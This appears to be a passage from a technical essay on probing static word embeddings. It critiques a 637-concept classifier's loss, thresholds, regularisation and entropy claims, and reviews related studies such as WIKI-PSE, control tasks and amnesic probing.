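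Some software avoids this by first dividing the outputs by their sum. The documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.keras.backend.categorical_crossentropy* gives an example with outputs of 0.5, 0.89 and 0.6, where the second class is correct. The literal formula gives −ln 0.89, or 0.12, but the documented result is 0.80, which is −ln(0.89/1.99). In *A Suspected Bug in categorical_crossentropy*, the GitHub user cheyennee (2023) came across the difference by giving two libraries the same three outputs, two almost 1 and the third almost 0, with the second class correct. Theano, an older library, returned a loss of practically zero, which matches the literal formula. TensorFlow returned 0.693, or ln 2, because rescaling left the correct class with only half of the total.

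Rescaling stops the network from predicting "yes" for everything, but it leaves the overall level of the outputs undetermined. Halving the four scores for "chair" gives 0.44, 0.37, 0.30 and 0.06. Each concept's share of the total stays the same, and the loss stays at 2.13. But with a threshold of 0.5, the original scores assign three concepts to "chair" and the halved scores assign none.

The loss determines the ratios between concepts. If concept i applies with probability q_i, its best share is q_i divided by the sum of all the q's, so a concept that is twice as probable as another should get twice the output. The loss therefore trains the network to rank the concepts correctly for a given word. But each word can have its own scale, so an output of 0.2 may mean different things for different words.

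Neither the paper nor DFKI-NLP's instructions for the code specify which version of the loss applies, but the published activation profiles rule out the literal one. It would have pushed all outputs towards 1, whereas Schwarzenberg and colleagues plot "listening" on an axis that ends at 0.16, "mafioso" on one that ends at 0.08 and "Berlin" on one that ends at 1.00. Rescaled categorical cross-entropy could produce such differences. So could ordinary binary cross-entropy, if the paper misnames the loss, because it is much easier to tell that Berlin is a city than to choose a concept for "listening".

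Adding up the trained network's 637 outputs for each training word could help decide between these two. Under unweighted binary cross-entropy, a concept's bias stops changing when the concept's average output equals its frequency, so the totals should average about 1.2, the average number of concepts per word. Under rescaled categorical cross-entropy, there is no reason to expect 1.2 or any other particular total.

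The paper doesn't mention class weights either. If the loss was binary, the profiles make a weight near 524 very unlikely. With that weight, a concept about which the vector contained no information would have an output of around 0.5, but "listening" has no output above 0.16.

### Where to put the threshold

Schwarzenberg and colleagues assigned a concept to a word if its output was above 0.5. They doubted this threshold, since many of the meaningful concepts for "listening" scored lower. Judging by the plot's axis, every concept for "listening" scored below 0.5, so this rule assigns the word no concepts.

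If the outputs are true probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of wrong answers. But this is the same standard by which a network that always answers "no" scores 99.8%. For F1, the best threshold is lower. Let s be the number of words that truly fall under a concept, a the number that the network assigns to it, and c the number of correct assignments. Precision is c/a and recall is c/s, so

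F1 = 2c / (a + s)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Assigning the concept to one more word, which has probability q of being a true instance, adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if q is greater than half the current F1.

The 637-concept network had a support-weighted F1 of 0.22. For a concept with that score, assigning any further word with a probability above 0.11, half the F1, would improve F1, but a threshold of 0.5 excludes words with probabilities between 0.11 and 0.5. The cutoff rises with F1, but since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold can't exceed 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore too strict for every concept that the network doesn't recognise almost perfectly.

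The same calculation shows that a class weight of 524 would be too large for this purpose. Using a weight of w with a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to using a threshold of 1/(1 + w) on the true probability. With w = 524, the network would assign every concept that was even slightly more probable than average, and precision would be very low. To get a threshold of 0.11, w has to be about 8.

Concepts differ in how well the network recognises them, so a separate threshold for each one makes sense. The usual method is to hold back some labelled words, try several thresholds on them and keep the one with the highest F1. But a held-back tenth of the data contains only about 18 positive words for an average concept, and about ten for a concept near the minimum of 100 instances. With ten positive words, each one changes recall by ten percentage points, and the best threshold may depend on two or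 three of them. Grouping similar concepts under one threshold makes the choice more stable. The held-back words must also be separate from the test set, because choosing the best of many thresholds on the test words would inflate the reported F1.

*Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026) proposes a method for single yes-or-no classifiers that keeps the threshold at 0.5 and adjusts the bias instead. It takes the score that 95% of the negative training examples fall below and the score that 25% of the positive ones fall below, and places the boundary at a weighted average of the two. If these scores are −4 and −2 and the weights are equal, the boundary is at −3, and adding 3 to every score moves the boundary to a probability of 0.5. This needs no extra data, but the weights matter a lot when positives are this rare. If the boundary were at the first score, 5% of the negatives would score above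 it, which is about 26 false assignments for every true member of the concept.

A ranked list, such as the ten highest-scoring concepts for each word, needs no threshold. This suits the 637-concept network well, because categorical cross-entropy, even when rescaled, trains it to rank a word's concepts correctly. Per-concept thresholds are riskier under that loss because they compare outputs across words, and those outputs may be on different scales.

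One can score such lists by precision at k, the share of the top k concepts that are correct. When labels are rare, this score is low even for a perfect network. With an average of 1.2 concepts per word, its precision at five is at most about 0.24. Unlike a threshold, a ranking also always gives a top ten, even for a vector of random numbers, so readers need to see the scores as well, or the list for a random vector as a comparison.

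Ranking words by their scores can also show what the network has learned when F1 does not. Suppose all nine test words for "salad" score between 0.2 and 0.3 on that concept, and every other word scores below 0.1. The network separates salads from everything else perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 its F1 for "salad" is 0.

### Weight penalties and other limits on memorising

Cross-entropy tends to make weights grow. Doubling all the output weights and biases in the "chair" example doubles the weighted sums, so the score for "furniture" rises from 0.88 to 0.98 and the score for "animal" falls from 0.12 to 0.02. The wrong score for "room" gets worse, from 0.60 to 0.69, but the total loss still falls from 1.48 to 1.33. No score crosses 0.5, so the predicted labels stay the same and the scores only move further from 0.5. Once the network classifies all its training words correctly, scaling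 up the weights and biases can keep lowering the loss indefinitely.

A weight penalty counteracts this growth. The most common penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, added to the loss, so making a weight larger reduces the total only if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the penalty. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) cites earlier work in which such a penalty made classifiers' probabilities appreciably more accurate while hardly changing their test error. It also cites evidence that focal loss keeps weights smaller. Both results are about classifiers that choose a single class, which are typically overconfident, with probabilities close to 1.

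Schwarzenberg and colleagues used a penalty factor of 10^−7 but did not specify the kind of penalty. A network with 300 hidden units has about 282,000 weights and biases. If the penalty was the squared kind and each weight and bias had a size of 0.05, their squares would add up to 705 and the penalty would be 0.00007. A network that gave every concept an equal share would have a rescaled categorical cross-entropy of ln 637 for each true label, or about 7.8 per word, which is roughly 110,000 times the penalty. Even if every weight grew to 1, the penalty would be only 0.03.

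So the penalty probably did little to prevent memorising. It is also unlikely to have determined the level of the outputs under a rescaled loss. Penalties often exempt biases, and when outputs are small, lowering all the biases by 1 multiplies every output by about 0.37 but leaves the loss almost unchanged. The level would then depend largely on the starting values and the course of training.

Another way to limit memorising is dropout, which sets a random selection of hidden units to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. With a dropout rate of one half, the hidden layer for "chair", (2, 0, 1), becomes (4, 0, 2), (4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2) or (0, 0, 0) with equal probability. The weighted sum for "furniture" is then 5.5, 4.5, −0.5 or −1.5. The average is still 2.0, but the network gets "furniture" wrong whenever the first unit is set to zero, so training spreads the evidence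 over more units. After training, the network uses all its units.

Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-back words, measured after each pass through the training data, stops falling. It adds almost no computation, but it gives all 637 concepts the same stopping point. The network may be memorising the examples of one concept while it is still learning another, and concepts with many instances have the most influence on when training stops.

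A narrower hidden layer limits the network more directly. Going from 300 hidden units to 50 cuts the number of weights and biases from about 282,000 to 47,500. All 637 scores then depend on 50 numbers, which forces related concepts to share them. If the layer is too narrow, the network can't represent distinctions that the vectors contain, and a low score reflects the classifier more than the embedding. Layers that are too wide have led to overfitting in work on feature norms, which are datasets of properties that people list or rate for words. Comparing several values on held-back words is the sensible way to choose a width, a dropout rate or a penalty, but Schwarzenberg and colleagues report no such comparison.

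### One shared network or 637 separate ones

Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained one network for all the concepts. The alternative is to train a separate classifier for each concept, such as one that predicts whether a word is a province.

With no hidden layer and binary cross-entropy, training 637 linear classifiers together has the same ideal result as training them one by one, because each concept has its own weights and its loss doesn't depend on any other concept's weights. This changes if the loss divides each output by a total over all the concepts, because each concept's loss then depends on the others' weights.

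A shared hidden layer also lets rare concepts benefit from the examples of related ones. Words labelled "composer", "artist" and "musician" can all help to train a hidden unit that responds to people in the arts, and the classifier for "choreographer" can use that unit even if it has only 100 examples of its own. A separate network for "choreographer" would have to learn the same thing from those 100. Using 637 separate networks with 300 hidden units each would also take about 57.7 million weights and biases, some 200 times as many as the shared network.

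Sharing a hidden layer has disadvantages too. Concepts with many examples influence the layer most, so it may be poorly suited to an unusual concept with few. With separate classifiers, each concept can have its own class weight, penalty and stopping point, and adding a concept later is simple. A shared network would need either retraining or a new output on a hidden layer trained without that concept.

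For interpreting embeddings, the main drawback of sharing a network between concepts is that a correct score is harder to explain. If a shared network recognises choreographers, it may do so partly because of what it learned about the space from the labels for composers and artists. The information still has to be in the vector, but a classifier trained on choreographers alone would have to find it without those other labels. Training both kinds of classifier on the same words would show how much the other labels improve the score. If a concept scores well only in the shared network, its score depends on the other concepts in the list and could change if they were removed.

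## What the 637-concept network reported

Schwarzenberg and colleagues tested the network on a fixed random tenth of the data, with the threshold of 0.5. The support-weighted averages over all concepts were 0.43 for precision, 0.16 for recall and 0.22 for F1. Support-weighted recall is the share of all true labels found, so the network found about 1,560 of 9,766. Assigning concepts at random would be right about once in 525 times, so the network clearly uses some information in the vectors.

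They also published scores for 13 individual concepts. The rounded scores are enough to work out the underlying counts. For "island", for example, a recall of 0.38 means the network found 24 of the 64 islands, and a precision of 0.96 means it made one false assignment.

| Concept | Support | Found | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| province | 36 | 29 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
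| choreographer | 16 | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| composer | 61 | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| district | 78 | 48 | 13 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| island | 64 | 24 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| artist | 70 | 25 | 19 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| locality | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The other six concepts were dish (support 34), legend (33), meal (17), location (14), delicacy (11) and salad (9). The network found none of their words, so all six have an F1 of 0.

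These 13 concepts make the network's recall look higher than it was overall. The network found 178 of their 472 words, or 38%, but only about 15% of the labels for the other 624 concepts. The average precision of 0.43 may be too low, because standard software gives a concept a precision of 0 if the network never assigns it, and with recall this low there are probably many such concepts.

### Why some concepts scored zero

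Schwarzenberg and colleagues suggest that the network does better on concepts with sharp boundaries, such as "province" and "choreographer", than on vaguer ones, such as "location" and "legend". They say they can't explain its failures on the food concepts.

The paper didn't measure how sharply each concept is defined, and other pairs in its results fit the sharpness explanation less well. "Island" has a sharper definition than "artist", but the network found about the same share of islands as of artists. A sharp definition may also matter less than distinctive contexts, since word2vec learns only from contexts. Choreographers' names tend to occur near words like "ballet" and "dance", whereas a legend can be a footballer, a singer or a ghost story.

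Rarity explains part of the pattern. All five concepts with more than 35 test words have an F1 of at least 0.44, and of the eight with fewer, only "choreographer" scores above 0.06. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because "choreographer" has only 16 test words, and so roughly 144 training words, while "dish" has about twice as many and scores 0.

Overlapping labels combined with the 0.5 threshold better explain the results for the foods. Suppose the network can identify food words, the graph puts each food under just one of "dish", "meal", "delicacy" and "salad", and nothing in the vector indicates which. If the labels are as common as in the test set, the best outputs are 0.48 for dish, 0.24 for meal, 0.15 for delicacy and 0.13 for salad. None reaches 0.5, so all four concepts get an F1 of 0 even though the network identifies every food.

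One could check this by running the trained network that DFKI-NLP published and seeing whether the four outputs add up to a much higher total for food words than for other words. If they don't, wrong labels are a more likely cause, and someone would have to go through the graph's entries for "dish" by hand. Random errors in the labels could lower the score of any concept, however sharp its boundary.

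### The profile of "listening"

The word "listening" was not in the network's training data. Schwarzenberg and colleagues compared the network's activation profile for the word with a simple baseline, the cosine similarity between the vector for "listening" and the vector for each concept's name. Sound, song and tune are in the top ten of both. The network's other seven concepts are track, record, musical instrument, verb, comment, stimulus and apps. The baseline's other seven are music, band, musician, album, folk, speaker and phone.

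The baseline mostly finds things that people mention together with listening. The network should differ, because its training labels record what a thing is, not what it is associated with. "Verb" is a good answer by that standard, since "listening" is a form of a verb. But listening isn't a song or a musical instrument, so much of the network's list also consists of associations. Neither top ten includes "activity" or "skill", which would be better answers, though these may not be among the 637 concepts.

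The baseline's top 25 also includes "personality", "finding", "filling", "great" and "work", and the network gives all of these very low outputs. "Finding" and "filling" probably score high on cosine because they have the same grammatical form as "listening" and so occur in similar positions in sentences. This is a weakness of using the concept's name, and the network was trained on information that the baseline doesn't use, since it learned "finding" from the words the graph lists under it. A fairer baseline would use the average vector of each concept's training words.

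The network also suppresses speaker, phone and organ, which Schwarzenberg and colleagues consider reasonable concepts for "listening". They argue that it replaces them with better ones, and they judge its top 25 to be more fitting overall. They reached this judgment by reading the two lists for one word themselves, without independent raters. Suppression is also weak evidence that the network picks out relevant concepts, because it gives low outputs to most concepts for most words, so it would suppress most of any 25 concepts picked at random.

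Three further profiles show the same mixture of membership and association:

- **"Berlin"** activates city, town and municipality, but also museum, airport and university, which are things that Berlin has.
- **"Mafioso"** activates villain and suspect, but also song, band and label.
- **"Jealousy"** activates feeling, emotion and trait, but also band, song and novel. The capital letter may be the reason, since a capitalised "Jealousy" in news text is often a title.

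### Low entropy does not mean accuracy

Schwarzenberg and colleagues' main claim for the method is that its profiles are "considerably less entropic" than those from cosine similarity. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread. To calculate it for a profile, one divides each score by the sum of all the scores, which gives shares p_i that add up to 1, and then computes

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The result is in bits. It is 0 if one concept has the whole total and highest if all concepts have equal shares. The maximum is 2 bits for four concepts and about 9.3 bits for 637.

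Suppose the cosine scores of "chair" for furniture, seat, room and animal are 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The shares are 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, and the entropy is 1.98 bits, almost the maximum. A network might give shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.24 bits. But if the 0.97 were for "animal" instead of "furniture", the entropy would still be 0.24 bits, because entropy doesn't depend on which concept has which share.

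Lower entropy also doesn't require new information. Raising each of the four cosine scores to the tenth power before computing the shares reduces the entropy from 1.98 to about 1.1 bits without changing the order of the concepts.

The network's profiles are concentrated because it was trained to match labels that mark, on average, only 1.2 of the 637 concepts. If the labels were shuffled among the training words, a large enough network could still memorise them, and it would then give each training word a sharp peak on a random concept. Low entropy therefore shows that the network has learned to choose few concepts, but the test scores are needed to judge whether it chooses the right ones.

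The comparison is also informal, because Schwarzenberg and colleagues base it on plots of unnormalised profiles and report no entropy values. Some of the cosines for "listening" are negative, so they can't be used directly as shares, and the baseline's entropy would depend on how one made them positive.

### Non-linear relations and points between words

Schwarzenberg and colleagues also say that the network can model non-linear relations between vectors and concepts. Any network with a hidden layer can do this, so the claim doesn't show that this one learned such relations. A hidden unit that replaces negative results with zero acts as a linear unit if its result is positive for every word. Only a comparison with a linear classifier could settle whether the non-linearity helps, and the paper doesn't report one.

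Another claim is that the network can interpret any point in the vector space, including points that match no word. This would be useful because some methods for studying neural networks produce such points. Activation maximisation, for example, searches for the input that most strongly activates a given unit. For an image classifier, the result is an image a person can look at, but for a language system it is a vector that usually matches no word.

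To demonstrate this, they moved in a straight line from the vector for "listening" to the vector for "speaking" and plotted the outputs for five concepts along the way. The outputs changed steadily, without oscillating. The network consists of multiplications, additions and continuous functions such as the sigmoid, so its outputs can't jump, even before training. Continuity doesn't rule out oscillation, though, so the steady curves are mild evidence that the network hasn't fitted erratic variations between these two words.

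The steady curves are not evidence of non-linear relations, because a linear classifier would always produce steady curves. In a linear classifier, a concept's weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so its sigmoid score can only rise, only fall or stay constant.

We also can't check whether the outputs between the words are correct, because no labeled word lies there. The points may even be unlike any word vector. For example, if two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.5, their midpoint is 13% shorter than either.

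Large language models also respond smoothly to points between words. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave several models inputs partway between the embeddings of two words, such as "apple" and "banana". The models gave definite answers about the mixture, although such inputs were very rare in their training and people have no corresponding concept. Networks therefore produce definite answers for points between words whether or not a right answer exists.

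### Information that is readable but not used

Schwarzenberg and colleagues suggest that the method reads vectors much as other language systems do. That is true only if those systems use the information the method reads. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, the first showing whether the word's tone is positive and the second whether the word names an animal. A program that sorts film reviews into good and bad might give the second number a weight of zero, while a concept classifier could still use it to identify every animal. Setting that number to zero in every vector would stop the classifier from identifying animals but leave the review program's answers unchanged.

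In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense couldn't help. They then trained a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a model's vectors, to identify tense. For one network, the probe identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Static word vectors can therefore carry information about a property into a network that doesn't need it for its task.

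Researchers measure a model's use of a property directly by removing the property and seeing what changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a Transformer that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

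| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe detected where phrases start, but removing this information caused no damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, although six is too few to rule out a relation.

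The size of the damage is less certain, because this method also removes other information. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions to erase grammatical relations such as subject and object. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated that experiment and found that removing random directions did even more harm. They then tried a more precise method that removes one direction per class, 41 in total. BERT's accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. For part of speech, the more precise method reduced accuracy only to 86.9%. So BERT uses both properties, but less than the first experiment suggested. This objection applies less to the result for phrases, since a method that removes too much should exaggerate the damage, but linear methods can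 leave behind non-linear traces of a property.

More recent experiments find the same gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses, but also show that it is often partial. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small Transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets. A probe could estimate how deeply nested a position was, with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the directions the probe used didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the network's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. But other interventions suggested that the network uses the nesting directions to find the matching bracket, so a removal test can miss a use elsewhere in the network.

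Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's internal vectors into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false answer. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. Alignment with the probe was therefore better than chance at identifying features the model uses, but it was not a reliable guide by itself.

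Of these experiments, the one in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to reading concepts from words. For names such as "Paris" or "dolphin", the researchers found directions in four language models that indicate the category or place one level up, such as France for Paris. They then tried to change the model's answer, for instance by subtracting the direction for France from "Paris" and adding the one for Germany. For people in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category 88% of the time, and the change worked 64% of the time. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the figures were 80% and 12%. A model may still use the category information when the change fails, since it may store that information along slightly different directions. But two models with similarly readable concepts can evidently differ a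 lot in how much those directions control their answers.

A probe can also read information that makes up only a very small part of a vector. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe by predicting a model's vectors from known properties. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a normal probe could recognise speech sounds, but those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variation in the vectors.

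Schwarzenberg and colleagues didn't compare their network with a second system. One could test their suggestion on a text classifier that uses the same word2vec vectors. The test would change the vector for a word such as "Ontario" until the concept network no longer labels it "province", then check whether the classifier's output changes more than it does after a random change of the same size. This is harder than removing a linear probe's directions, because a network with a hidden layer may have no single direction for "province". One would have to search for a small change to the vector that lowers the "province" output and barely changes the other 636.

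## Thirty-four Wikipedia classes and the choice between simple and powerful classifiers

Schwarzenberg and colleagues left open whether a linear classifier would have done as well as their network. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of classifier in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, on a similar task with 34 broad classes, such as food, organization and location. Their dataset, WIKI-PSE, also includes how often a word occurs with each of its meanings, so it can be used to measure how well a single vector preserves a rare meaning.

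### How links give words their classes

Wikipedia's editors link words to articles, and the target of a link shows which meaning they intended. For example, "apple" links to the fruit in a sentence about mixing apple with sweeter juices, and to the company in two others about a smartwatch and an app. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked up the type of each linked article in an existing scheme of 113 types, so "apple" has two classes, food and organization.

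The scheme assigns types to whole articles, so some labels are wrong for individual sentences. Karl Marx is a person, an author and a politician, and every mention of him would get all three types even if the sentence concerns only one. To reduce this noise, the researchers merged the finer types into 34 general ones, so Marx is labelled only as a person.

They trained word vectors on the same text, about 550 million words, and treated linked occurrences of a word as a separate vocabulary item from unlinked ones. The vector for linked "apple" therefore comes only from occurrences with a known class. The labels and vectors of the 637-concept network were not matched in this way. A link of several words, such as a person's full name, counts as one item.

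About 276,000 items had at least one class, and roughly 16% of them had more than one. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took all the items with more than one class, added an equal number with one class, and split them at random into training and test sets of 44,250 each. These items have 1.75 classes on average, so zeros outnumber ones by about 18 to 1, compared with 524 to 1 for the 637 concepts.

### Does a hidden layer help?

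Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and compared three kinds. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, with no hidden layer. Nearest-neighbour classification goes by the classes of the training words with the closest vectors. The third kind is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. These are the micro-averaged F1 scores on skip-gram vectors of four sizes:

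| Dimensions | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.723 | 0.738 | 0.773 |
| 200 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.786 |
| 300 | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.787 |
| 400 | 0.747 | 0.727 | 0.786 |

A baseline that assigns each class at random, at its rate in the training data, scores 0.273. Its expected score is Σp_c²/Σp_c, where p_c is the fraction of words to which class c applies. This would be only 0.05 if all 34 classes were equally common. A few classes, led by location, person and organization, must therefore supply most of the labels, and the scores in the table depend little on rare classes such as law or color.

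Larger vectors help logistic regression but hurt the nearest-neighbour method. With 400 dimensions, a word's five nearest neighbours belong to 1.42 times as many different classes as with 200. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that larger vectors can encode peculiarities of individual words, which then affect the overall similarity.

They conclude from the network's lead over logistic regression that linear classifiers are "insufficient for semantic probing". A hidden layer could well help with broad classes. Suppose one coordinate, x, is −1 for fruits, 1 for cheeses and 0 for everything that isn't food. A linear score at 0 is always the average of the scores at −1 and 1, so it can't be high for both foods and low in between. Two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) solve the problem, because their sum is 1 for both foods and 0 for everything else. But a real vector has 300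 coordinates, and in 300 dimensions a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of 301 points, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. It may therefore still be able to separate a class that consists of a few dozen compact groups.

A second test by the same researchers weakens their conclusion. To include two public sets of static vectors, GloVe and fastText, they kept only single words that appear in both vocabularies. This left 13,000 words each for training and testing, with an average of 2.67 classes per word. All the vectors have 300 dimensions, and the "own vectors" come from a version of skip-gram that takes word order into account.

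| Vectors | Training words | Logistic regression | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own vectors, full dataset | 44,250 | 0.760 | 0.797 |
| Own vectors, shared words only | 13,000 | 0.711 | 0.715 |
| GloVe | 13,000 | 0.667 | 0.685 |
| fastText | 13,000 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

With the same vectors, the network's lead falls from 0.037 to 0.004, and logistic regression is slightly ahead on fastText. The fastText result contradicts the first test's ranking of the classifiers, although Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues write that this test confirms it. They don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so differences of 0.002 or 0.004 are too small to interpret.

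The lead may have shrunk because a hidden layer needs more examples, or because the layer helped mainly with the full names and other multi-word items that the second test left out. Training both classifiers on 13,000 random items from the full dataset would distinguish these explanations. Part of the original lead may also come from the threshold. If the classifiers used the usual 0.5, that was too strict for an F1 of about 0.75 and would have lowered the score of whichever classifier gave less extreme outputs.

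The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that a hidden layer adds about four points on the large dataset and zero to two on the small one. Even the small dataset has about 1,000 positive examples per class, several times as many as the 637-concept network had per concept. That network's shared hidden layer could pool examples from related concepts, but the WIKI-PSE results aren't strong evidence that the network beat a linear classifier.

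### Rare meanings of a word

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues define the dominance of a class as its share of a word's linked occurrences. In the three sentences about "apple", organization has a dominance of 67% and food 33%. They measured recall at each level of dominance, using the network with one hidden layer and 400-dimensional vectors. Recall fell sharply when dominance was below about 30%.

This happens because word2vec learns a word's vector from its contexts. If nine out of ten occurrences of "apple" refer to the company, words such as "software" and "shares" determine most of the vector, and "juice" and "pie" have little influence. The food classifier will then probably miss "apple".

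One possible explanation is that a single vector cannot represent several meanings. To test this, the researchers trained a separate vector for each combination of word and class, such as "apple" as food and "apple" as organization, then summed each word's vectors in two ways. The uniform sum gives every meaning the same weight, while the weighted sum multiplies each vector by its meaning's dominance. If the organization vector were (1, 0) and the food vector (0, 1), with dominances of 90% and 10%, the uniform sum would be (1, 1) and the weighted sum (0.9, 0.1).

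| Vector for each word (300 dimensions) | Logistic regression | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sum | 0.800 | 0.832 |
| Ordinary skip-gram | 0.745 | 0.787 |
| Weighted sum | 0.699 | 0.752 |

At a dominance of 30%, the classifiers found about 90% of the classes in the uniform sums. So one vector can hold several meanings, and the classifiers miss the rare ones mainly because the frequent ones outweigh them. Changing the mixture also mattered more than changing the classifier, since logistic regression on uniform sums beat the network on ordinary vectors. But the uniform sum isn't a practical improvement, because building it for a test word requires knowing the word's classes, which the classifier is supposed to predict.

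The number of occurrences matters as well as the share. Recall was high for all three kinds of vector once a meaning had more than about 20 occurrences, so some of the failures at low dominance come from a lack of examples.

Most applications may not need the rare meanings. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also used the vectors to classify names and nouns in sentences. The weighted sum scored 65.4%, ordinary vectors 64.6% and the uniform sum 61.6%. With the uniform sum, the system classified "Friday" as a location in a sentence about an announcement made on a Friday, because there is a place called Friday Mountain.

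They then trained classifiers to tell from the vector alone whether a word has one class or several. The network was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a classifier that used only the word's frequency and 50% for guessing. However, the network may be recognising full names rather than detecting a mixture of meanings. The items it most confidently judged ambiguous include "liberty", "green" and "smith", while those it judged unambiguous are mostly full names, such as "Tom Cibulec". A full name nearly always belongs to one class, so recognising full names would produce many right answers. The network also judged "Sam Wyche" unambiguous, although that name has two classes, person and event. On a second dataset, with 26 categories of nouns, the network scored 73.0% and frequency alone 67.3%, a much smaller lead.

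### Control tasks

In a static embedding, every word has its own vector, so the vector identifies the word and therefore determines all its labels. A powerful enough classifier could work like a lookup table, memorizing any label for the words in its training data, even one assigned by coin toss. This is the main argument for using simple classifiers.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on embeddings from ELMo, a network that produces contextual embeddings, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech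 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is hardly better than the linear probe on real tags, but it can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units reduced memorising with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout didn't reduce it. Hewitt and Liang don't reject hidden layers altogether, since one raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3% on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically.

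Hewitt and Liang's result doesn't undermine the network's lead on WIKI-PSE. Most words in their test sentences also occurred in training with the same random tags, so a classifier could score well by memorising them. The test items in WIKI-PSE are all new, so memorisation wouldn't help, and no classifier could predict random labels for them better than chance. For static vectors with separate test words, the greater danger is that the classifier learns a related category instead of the intended class, which requires a different kind of control.

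### The argument from information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a vector R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A probe's average cross-entropy loss, in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit for the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter limit. On this view one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

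But the same theory makes the estimate uninformative. Processing data can't add information about a label, and a reversible process doesn't remove any. If every word has a different vector, the vector contains as much information about the word's classes as the word itself. Suppose "food" applies to a quarter of the vocabulary, which makes the uncertainty about whether a word is in the class 0.81 bits. The word2vec vector removes all 0.81 bits, but so does the word's spelling, and so would a different random number for each word. Pimentel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for BERT, whose vectors contain the same information as the original sentence, and question whether probing makes sense.

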